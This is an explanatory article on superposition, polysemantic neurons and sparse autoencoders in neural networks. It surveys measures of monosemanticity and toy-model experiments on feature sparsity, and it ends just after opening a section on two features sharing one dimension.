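# What makes features single-concept in sparse autoencoders and toy models of superposition

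## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or an image, into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained network does from these internal numbers. This would be much easier if each unit in a layer stood for one recognisable concept, but many units do not, especially in language models. Some researchers build very small networks, known as toy models, to find out why units come to mix concepts. Others train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the internal numbers of a large model, hoping that each unit of the SAE will represent one concept. In both cases, whether single-concept units appear depends heavily on a few settings.

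### Neurons and features

Here, a neuron is one unit of the network under study, read after its activation function, a simple nonlinear function applied to each unit separately. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of neurons that are hard to interpret. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so seeing it fire reveals very little about the input. Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, while a neuron that responds to a single feature is monosemantic.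 According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), connectionist researchers were already discussing the possibility of polysemantic neurons in the early 1980s. Neuroscientists call the phenomenon mixed selectivity.

"Feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts any property that people can understand, but a network may well represent properties that nobody has understood yet. The third counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third definition in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add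 the causal condition that a structure in the activations counts as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and influences the behaviour that goes with it.

Here a feature is a property of the input that a network represents. In synthetic data the features are known, because they are the variables from which the experimenter generated the data. This is the main advantage of synthetic data, and most of the controlled evidence depends on it.

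Nearly all of this research assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction. A layer with m neurons produces m numbers for each input, and those numbers fix a point in an m-dimensional space, the activation space. If fᵢ is the value of feature i on some input and wᵢ is that feature's direction, the activation vector is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

and one reads a feature back by projecting h onto its direction, that is, by taking the dot product of the two. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". There are exceptions. Language models appear to lay out the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, which take up two dimensions each, and Barez and colleagues call the assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

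### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron is itself a direction, along a single axis of the space. Features need not line up with these axes, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens if they don't. Its example has two features, A and B, and two neurons whose responses may be negative. It first puts each feature on its own axis, then turns both directions by 45 degrees.

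| Input | Neuron 1, aligned | Neuron 2, aligned | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, value 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B alone, value 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, so projecting onto A's direction returns the exact value of A, whatever the value of B. Rotating back restores the original arrangement without loss. There is no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions.

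Some layers are more likely than others to end up rotated in this way. A ReLU acts on each axis separately and would set the −0.71 in the table to zero, so training favors features that lie near the axes. Elhage and colleagues call such a layer's axes a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer (the running total that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to) has no such step, so we should expect its axes to be polysemantic even if the model has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

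Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. A readout along one direction then also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This false signal is called interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as requiring both that the directions overlap and that some decoder can recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The rotated pair does not meet this definition because its directions do not overlap.

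A model with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes, but neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't outnumber them. Rotation is one reason, but not the only one. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word correctly but must guess among three words in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69.

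A count of polysemantic neurons does not measure superposition. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each possible cause.

### Why sparse features can share dimensions

A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs. A single dimension can store two features that are each either present or absent, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. One readout recovers the first feature by keeping only positive values, and another recovers the second by flipping the sign and then doing the same. Recovery is perfect unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both look absent. If each feature is independently present on one input in a hundred, they cancel on about one input in ten thousand.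 If each is present half the time, they cancel on a quarter of inputs, and Shi and colleagues calculate that the arrangement is then no better than storing only one feature.

The ReLU matters as much as the features' rarity. Without it, a readout of this shared dimension is linear and can explain at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so in a larger space each pair of features can overlap only slightly. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias removes small amounts of interference. Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for sharing dimensions, while *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent features may need directions with less interference.

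All of this assumes that features occur more or less independently, but in real text they do not. Prieto and colleagues compressed records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia, and found that related words came to share directions. This sharing was helpful. For example, the presence of "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". Interference between correlated features can be useful signal, so conclusions from toy data with independent features need some caution.

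### The toy model and the sparse autoencoder

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is a network trained to reconstruct generated vectors of known features, most of which are zero on any given input. The network compresses each vector into fewer dimensions, then expands it again using the same weights, a bias and a ReLU. If the features are sparse enough, the network represents more of them than it has hidden dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the features are known, researchers can check how the network represents each one.

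An SAE takes as input an activation vector from another model, which presumably already holds many features in superposition. Its hidden layer has more units than the input has dimensions, and the aim is to separate these features. SAEs are easy to confuse with the toy model because both are autoencoders, which reconstruct their own input. Polysemantic hidden units are expected in the toy model because its hidden layer holds features in superposition, but a polysemantic hidden unit in an SAE, called a latent, is a failure to separate features.

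An SAE has an encoder, an activation function and a decoder. For an activation vector h with m entries and an SAE with n latents:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E has one row for each latent. Multiplying E by the activation vector h scores how well h matches each row, and the bias b shifts the scores. The activation function σ turns the scores into latent activations z, most of which should be zero. The decoder matrix D has one column for each latent, and each column is a direction in the original activation space. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation, then adds the results and a constant vector c to get the reconstruction ĥ. Some versions also subtract c from h before encoding. The columns of D are the SAE's estimates of the feature directions w in the earlier sum.

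In the standard form, training minimises, on average over a very large number of activation vectors,

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activation sizes multiplied by a coefficient λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE without a sparsity term could reconstruct its input without separating anything, while too high a λ drives so many latents to zero that information is lost. The loss penalises activation sizes instead of the number of active latents, which would be the more natural choice, because that number stays constant under small changes in the weights and so provides no useful gradient for training.

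Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. Halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual recipe prevents this by fixing each decoder column at length one.

The encoder is crude compared with the methods mathematicians have for finding sparse combinations. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method could recover features the model cannot use. They also called the latents "features", as much of the literature does. It is safer to keep the terms separate, because a latent may match a feature, a mixture of several, a fragment of one, or nothing in particular.

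### What the designer sets

Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents n, which limits how many separate directions the SAE can learn. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. A large dictionary may not contain equally many features, or even equally many working latents. In an SAE with 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million were alive. The rest were dead latents, which never activate.

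L0 is the average number of latents active per input, and it controls how many directions the SAE may combine to explain one activation vector. On synthetic data, it can be compared with the true L0, the average number of true features active. For language models, which offer no such reference, Barez and colleagues report that designers who set L0 directly have commonly picked values between 32 and 150.

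The activation function determines which latents are active and what values they pass to the decoder. ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation, TopK keeps only the k largest, and JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold learned for each latent.

Regularisation adds terms to the reconstruction error, chiefly the L1 penalty. These terms steer training towards some of the many possible reconstructions over others. They can also have side effects. For example, the L1 penalty makes active latents smaller than they should be, which is called shrinkage.

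These four settings are not independent. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, L0 depends on the chosen λ, whereas in a TopK SAE the designer sets L0 directly and needs no L1 penalty. A comparison of the two designs that ignores L0 may therefore measure the effect of different sparsity levels instead of the effect of the design.

Ablation studies are designed to separate such effects. The experimenter changes or removes one design factor, holds everything else fixed, trains again and compares the results. One such study examined the Gated SAE, a design that separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its size. It attributed a small part of the improvement to the removal of shrinkage and most of it to better directions. Interpretability researchers also use "ablation" to mean switching off a neuron or latent in a trained model to see what the model loses. Shi and colleagues cite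 a neuron that detects French text. Switching it off raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Below, "ablation study" always has the first meaning, and setting a unit to zero is called "knock-out".

### From 2022 to 2026

The toy models of 2022 showed that superposition can arise in a trained network, and several groups then tried to reverse it with SAEs. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues and, independently, Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to language models and obtained latents that were easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024 researchers trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and introduced the Gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs. Work in 2025 and 2026 raised doubts about the method. SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than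 half of their latents, and Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Researchers also began to test SAEs more often on synthetic data, where the true features are known. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on such data. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered all the true features. In one setting of *Beyond SAEs* (2026), with 12,000 true directions, a ReLU design and a TopK design explained about the same share of the variance, 44% and 41%, but scored 0.55 and 0.05 on one measure of recovering those directions.

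## Measuring whether a unit stands for one concept

Comparing toy models or SAEs requires a measure of success, and the choice of measure can determine which one scores better. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five criteria in use for calling a unit monosemantic. Researchers may call a unit monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has behaviour that a short description covers, plays one causal role in the model's computation, or can't be split into smaller components. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The paper argues that only two conditions make a unit monosemantic: it corresponds to a single causally relevant variable, and splitting it further wouldn't improve the explanation. Most scores test coherence, detection or description instead, so even a very good score is only indirect evidence of monosemanticity.

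### The response ratio for neurons

In a toy model the experimenter can switch the known features on one at a time. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, did this with each feature at strength 1 and recorded how strongly every neuron responded. For each neuron they then computed

r = (largest response to any one feature) / (sum of the responses to all features)

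Negative responses count as zero in the sum, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero for neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds to three features with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a ratio of 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9. A neuron that responds to only one feature has a ratio of 1, and one that responds equally to all N features has a ratio of 1/N.

Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if its ratio exceeds 0.999, so the neuron in the example fails. They admit that the threshold is arbitrary. Its exact value matters little for the many neurons in their trained models with ratios almost exactly 1, but it does affect some results. In one model, 4 of the 512 features had only neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999, which would have qualified as monosemantic under a threshold of 0.9.

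A strict threshold makes sense when there are many features, because small responses add up. A neuron that responds with 1 to its own feature and 0.0001 to each of 511 others has a ratio of about 0.95. So does a neuron that responds with 1 to its own feature and 0.05 to a single other feature, although most people would find the second neuron's flaw much easier to describe. The ratio doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to plot the responses as well.

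Testing features one at a time can also miss responses to combinations. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(1.5C + 0.6A + 0.6B − 0.7). Feature C alone produces an output of 0.8, while A or B alone produces 0, so the ratio is a perfect 1. But if A and B occur together without C, the neuron outputs 0.5. The ratio is most trustworthy when features are sparse and independent, because such combinations are then uncommon.

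The ratio also describes neurons, not coverage. Every neuron in a model could score 1 while half the features had no neuron at all, so one should also count the features that have a neuron of their own. (Feature dimensionality, the share of a dimension that each feature gets, is a separate measure and belongs with the effects of sparsity.)

### Matching latents to known directions

When an SAE is trained on synthetic data, the experimenter knows the true features but not which latent should represent each one. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents a benchmark designed for this problem, with 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions and correlations and hierarchies among the features. The paper recommends testing SAEs with 4,096 latents on it.

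Their main measure of direction is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Despite the name, it is an average of cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. One compares every decoder column with every true direction, ignoring the sign, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The MCC is the average similarity over the pairs. Here is a small case with two latents and two features:

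| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Latent 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Pairing latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B gives a total of 0.9. The opposite pairing gives 1.5, so the MCC is 1.5/2 = 0.75. This is fairly high even though both latents resemble A more than they resemble B. Such duplication can be measured by uniqueness, the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Here it is 1/2, because A is the best match for both latents.

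Neither uniqueness nor the MCC is enough alone. Uniqueness doesn't measure how good the best match is, so a latent with a best similarity of 0.2 counts as much as one with 0.99. The MCC averages over only as many pairs as there are items in the smaller set. An SAE with 4,096 perfect decoder columns would therefore have an MCC of 1 on the benchmark even though 12,288 features had no latent.

Other researchers match decoder columns to true directions differently. Korznikov and colleagues count a true direction as recovered if any decoder column has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so one column can match several directions. Shi and colleagues warn against treating the studies' percentages as the same measure of recovery, because the studies also differ in their data and dictionary sizes.

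### Direction is not detection

MCC and uniqueness depend only on the decoder. Whether a latent fires at the right moments depends on the encoder, and that needs a separate test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and count any activation above zero as firing. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them as

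F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and is high only if both are high. The benchmark reports the average of each over all latents.

A latent's decoder column can point exactly along a feature even if the latent detects that feature poorly. Suppose a feature is present on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and three latents have decoder columns that point exactly along it. The latents differ only in how much evidence it takes for them to fire.

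| Encoder threshold | Cosine similarity | Correct firings | False firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 1.00 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| About right | 1.00 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Too low | 1.00 | 100 | 300 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Accuracy would be a poor substitute for F1 here because the feature is rare. A latent that never fired would still be correct on 99% of the inputs.

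In trained SAEs too, a latent can match a feature's direction but fail to activate when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal with 22 features whose directions an SAE had matched at a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, the latents for 2 of these features never activated when their feature was present, compared with as many as 17 in a degraded SAE.

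The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more from input to input, MCC rose and F1 fell for every SAE design they tested. They argue that strong variation makes a feature's direction stand out but makes its weakest occurrences hard to tell from interference. Whether varied strengths appear to help or hurt SAEs therefore depends on which score is reported.

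A linear readout can clearly detect features better than the SAE encoders did, so their weak detection isn't due to missing information. The best SAE on the standard benchmark reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with the true labels, reached 0.974 on the same kind of activations. The comparison is slightly uneven because the classifiers covered the 4,096 most frequent features, while the SAE's average covers whichever features its latents matched.

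### Scores for models whose features are unknown

The true feature directions in a real language model are unknown, so researchers use proxy measures. Automated interpretability scoring is probably the most familiar. In the version adopted by the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads text that activates a latent and writes a description of what the latent responds to. The model is then given new sequences, including some that activate the latent at various strengths and some random controls, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

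This accuracy measures how predictable a latent is from its description, so a high score doesn't show that the latent stands for one concept. "Cat faces and the fronts of cars" would accurately describe the Inception neuron mentioned earlier, and a judge given that description could predict the neuron's behaviour well. One also has to read the description and check whether it names one thing. Some researchers nevertheless treat the accuracy itself as a measure of monosemanticity. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), for example, takes a high score on a similar test to mean that a latent represents a single coherent concept.

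Random controls make the test easier still. A latent for the month of December might get the description "dates", and this would separate its activating examples from random text quite well, since most random text contains no dates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more demanding test called DAME, in which the judge must put unseen examples of low, medium and high activation in the right order. In the general framework behind it, the score for a description is the improvement over an uninformative guess:

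lift = (average score with the description) − (average score of the baseline)

A vague description such as "dates" should be much less useful for ordering examples than for distinguishing them from random text. But even a perfect ordering would not show whether the language model uses the latent's direction.

Sparse probing starts from a named concept, such as positive sentiment, rather than from a latent. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept. Karvonen and colleagues then select the k latents whose average activations differ most between the two groups, train a linear classifier on those latents alone, and report its accuracy. They tested k = 1, 2 and 5 but focused on 1, because ideally there would be one latent per concept.

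Good accuracy at k = 1 shows that some latent separates the two groups of texts, but that latent may also respond to other things. A latent that fires on both French text and recipes will look like an excellent French detector in any dataset without recipes. Sparse probing is also limited to concepts that someone has labeled, and like automated scoring, it can't establish that the model uses the concept.

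Seed agreement requires neither labels nor descriptions. It is the share of an SAE's latents that have a close counterpart in a second SAE, trained on the same data with the same settings but from a different seed. One way to compute it is to pair the two sets of decoder columns one to one, as for the MCC, and count the pairs above a chosen cosine similarity. (Comparing the columns of a single SAE with one another is a different test, useful mainly for setting L0.)

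If the latents were the model's real features, both runs should find them, so low agreement suggests that at least one run has not found them. High agreement is weaker evidence because two runs can make the same mistake. For example, if two features nearly always occur together, both SAEs may merge them into one latent and still agree perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that stable units tend to be more monosemantic. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between stability and monosemanticity across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE. But the paper connects stability with how distinguishable the units are, so the result is only indirect evidence about seed agreement. A correlation across whole SAEs is also little help in deciding whether to trust a particular latent.

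### Scores built for monosemanticity

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, wanted a score for individual latents that needs no concept labels. They worked mainly with CLIP, a model that handles images and text together. Their MonoSemanticity score asks whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. A separate image model turns every image into a vector, and the similarity s of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors. If a₁ and a₂ are the latent's activations on the two images, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

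score = sum of (a₁ × a₂ × s) over all pairs / sum of (a₁ × a₂) over all pairs

so pairs of strongly activating images count most. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. Under that version, a latent that fired on only a few images would score near zero however alike they were. The released code uses the weighted average given here, according to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

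To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of 16 images, each taken from one unit's strongest activations, and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They put 1,000 questions to 71 people and collected three answers to each. The majority chose the set from the higher-scoring unit 79.0% of the time. This figure was 93.5% when the two scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, but only 55.7% when they were within 0.1 of each other. Chance would give 50%, so small differences in this score are weak grounds for choosing between latents.

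Participants answered a question largely about similarity, which the score also measures, but similarity is not quite the same as having one meaning. Both breadth and polysemanticity lower the score. Suppose a latent fires equally for koalas and for hockey, with an average similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0 between them. Half of all pairs are mixed, so the latent scores about 0.45. A latent for one broad concept, such as "animal", could get the same score because animals look different from one another.

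It also depends on the image model that supplies the vectors. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, computed it with three such models and consistently got the highest scores with CLIP and the lowest with DINOv3. CLIP places all images closer together to begin with. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. Scores are thus comparable only if the image model is the same, and even then one should know the score of a latent that fires equally on everything. (For SAEs trained on models of geographic location, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings* found that a frozen decoder already achieved 83 to 87% of the trained score above that level.)

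Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which doesn't need an outside model. It takes the images that activate a given latent and measures how much the sets of latents active on them overlap. For two images, it divides the number of latents active on both by the number active on either. They expect a latent for birds' wings, for example, to fire often with latents for beaks and feathers. In one of their examples, a latent that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05, compared with about 0.3 on the similarity-based score. The weakness is that the score depends on the SAE being evaluated. If most of the SAE's latents mix concepts in the same way, the sets may still overlap heavily, which would hide the problem.

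For language models, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, start from a labelled concept such as toxicity. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score uses decision trees, classifiers that make a series of yes-or-no splits, and combines three quantities:

- Capacity is the accuracy of the best single latent at telling texts with the concept from texts without it.
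- The local score is twice the drop in accuracy after removing that latent and using the next best one. If one latent holds the whole concept, accuracy drops from 1 to chance, 0.5, and the local score is 1.
- The global score is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more latents to the best one.

The final score is the capacity multiplied by the average of the local and global scores. In one worked example, an SAE for Llama 3 has a capacity of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. These rounded values give 0.75 × 0.445, or about 0.33, compared with the reported score of 0.34.

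Härle and colleagues then compared an ordinary SAE with a guided one, which they trained with concept labels so that a designated latent would represent each concept. Averaged over three datasets, the ordinary SAE scored 0.27 and the guided SAE 0.52. Removing the ordinary SAE's best latent barely changed accuracy, and the ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the guided SAE's single best one.

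An SAE with no information about the concept would have a final score of 0.25, not 0, because its capacity would be 0.5, its local score 0 and its global score 1. The ordinary SAE's 0.27 looks barely better than that, although its best latent was right 70% of the time. Both SAEs kept 2,048 latents active at once, far more than designers commonly choose, so the result may not carry over to sparser SAEs. The guided SAE also had the advantage of training on labels for the concepts in the test.

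A deeper problem with the name is that the score measures whether a single latent represents a concept, not whether that latent also represents other concepts. Like sparse probing, it would not reveal that the best toxicity latent also responds to something absent from the dataset. An SAE also scores lower if it splits toxicity into separate latents for profanity and hate speech, even if each latent has a clear meaning.

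### When two meanings share a word

In a real language model, words with several meanings provide some known concepts to test an SAE against. We know that "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, so we can check whether an SAE represents the two meanings differently. Minegishi and colleagues (2025) evaluated SAEs on how they represent such words. This kind of test doesn't rely on a judge's description of a latent, but it only tests whether an SAE separates meanings of the same word, not whether a latent mixes concepts with no word in common.

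It also raises the question of what a shared response means. If a neuron fires for both kinds of bank, it may be compressing two unrelated concepts. Or it may simply be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these explanations with a factorial design, which varies two factors independently. They took 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word, and formed four kinds of sentence pair:

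| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as lender in both sentences | "bank" as lender, "bank" as riverside |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

For each pair they measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the word in question. If overlap came mainly from meaning, synonyms should overlap more than the two kinds of bank. They found the reverse in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. To express the size of the effect, they divided the difference between the two mixed conditions by the full range:

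R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

A positive R means that a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as expected if the model resolves the intended meaning gradually. R stayed above zero in every layer of every model tested.

Some SAE latents still fail to distinguish between two meanings of a word. Ait Hou and Hwa call a latent sense-blind if it fires for both meanings and its average activations on the two differ by less than half a standard deviation. Across layers of GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36% of the latents that were active for the ambiguous words tested were sense-blind. An SAE with four times as many latents gave similar figures for GPT-2.

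The figure of up to 36% covers only latents that were active for words with several meanings, so it is not the share of all latents that are polysemantic. The estimated difference for any one latent is also noisy, because it is based on about ten sentences per meaning. More importantly, a latent can be sense-blind without being polysemantic. For example, one that detects nouns should respond equally to both kinds of bank. The paper's main example is a GPT-2 latent that is sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form, but a latent that fires on nearly half of all inputs can hardly be detecting one particular word.

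The evidence from individual neurons is stronger. Ait Hou and Hwa identified neurons that respond consistently to one word and much less to others, without using any information about meanings. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons were sense-blind and only 0.1% clearly favoured one meaning. When they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for such word detectors, 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6 lost that label, and the average across layers was 10.4%. They consider these figures conservative because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. Word form therefore accounts for some apparent polysemanticity, although most of the flagged neurons kept the label in this test.

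Whether a latent for the word "bank" counts as monosemantic depends on its intended use. A word form is a property of the input, so the latent may represent a single feature, but it does little to help someone find or edit only what the model represents about lenders. Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a latent's strongest examples all contain the same word and, if they do, testing the latent on that word's other meanings.

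## Varying feature sparsity in a toy model

In a toy model, the experimenter knows the features and decides how often each one occurs. Elhage and colleagues used this control to test whether rare features share dimensions. They varied the density of the features in the training data and observed how the network arranged them.

### The network and its data

Each input is a list of n feature values. Every feature is independently zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value, uniform between 0 and 1, so p is the feature density. The network has m hidden dimensions, fewer than n, and computes

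h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column wᵢ for each feature, and this column is the feature's direction in the hidden layer. Written out for a single feature, the reconstruction is

xᵢ′ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + sum over all other features j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference, and the bias bᵢ shifts the total up or down. Training minimises the average of

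I₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + I₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − xₙ′)²

where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a feature would help a real network with its task. If the network represents a feature fully, the squared length ‖wᵢ‖² is close to 1. If it drops the feature, the length is close to 0 and the bias supplies the feature's average value instead.

The hidden layer has no activation function, so it has no privileged basis. The experiment can therefore test whether features share dimensions, but not whether individual neurons are monosemantic. Testing that would require a ReLU in the hidden layer as well.

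### Two changes, one at a time

The main experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Elhage and colleagues first compared the network with a linear version that lacked only the output ReLU. The linear network represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, regardless of how sparse the features were.

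They then kept the ReLU and varied the density. With dense features (p = 1), the ReLU network behaved like the linear one. As the density fell, the network began to represent more than five features by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions until the density was much lower. So superposition needed both the ReLU and sparse features.

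In a smaller case with five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features when features were dense. At a density of 0.2, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 0.1, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The pattern was the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions, and researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research independently reproduced the basic results.

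Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions is roughly the number of features represented, so dividing the number of dimensions by this sum gives the dimensions per feature. As the density fell, this ratio stayed close to 1 over a wide range of densities, then close to 1/2 over another. At 1/2, the network represents about 60 features, and the other 340 are missing from the hidden layer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this partial representation, as opposed to full representation, where every feature has a direction.

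An SAE trained on a toy model's hidden layer can't recover features that the toy model dropped, so one should check the lengths of the feature directions before counting those features as failures. If the toy model represents no more than m features, the data were probably too dense to produce superposition for the SAE to undo.

### Why rarity makes overlap cheap

For a linear network, Elhage and colleagues write the loss, up to constants, as

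Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, an effect that *Toy Models of Superposition* calls feature benefit. The second sum is the loss from interference between features. It squares each overlap, so a negative overlap adds as much loss as a positive one of the same size, and a linear network never lowers its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions.

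The ReLU changes the second sum. To see how, group the inputs by how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ collects the losses on inputs with exactly k active features. L₀ only penalises positive biases. As p falls, the terms for two or more active features shrink fastest, which leaves L₁ as the term that shapes the solution. For a feature active at full strength, it is

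Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Suppose feature i is active, feature j is not, and their directions have a dot product of −0.8. With no bias, the network computes −0.8 for feature j, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. Negative interference therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is active. With a dot product of +0.3, the network would incorrectly output 0.3 for feature j. A bias of −0.3 would remove this error, but it would also lower the output for feature j when it is active, so the network needs a slightly longer direction to compensate.

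How much L₁ dominates depends on the number of features and their density. With 20 features at 1% density, about 82% of inputs are empty, 17% have one active feature and under 2% have more. With 400 features at the same density, about 91% of inputs have at least two active features. L₁ can still be a fair guide in that case, because each feature in the trained networks often overlaps with only a few others, which are rarely active at the same time as it.

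*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies the limit of high sparsity by giving every input exactly one active feature. The loss can then be written in closed form, but two features with opposite directions are never active together, which is the only case where opposite directions do harm.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension, and its losses take only a few lines to work out. Elhage and colleagues did an analysis of this kind, but the figures below come from a separate calculation.

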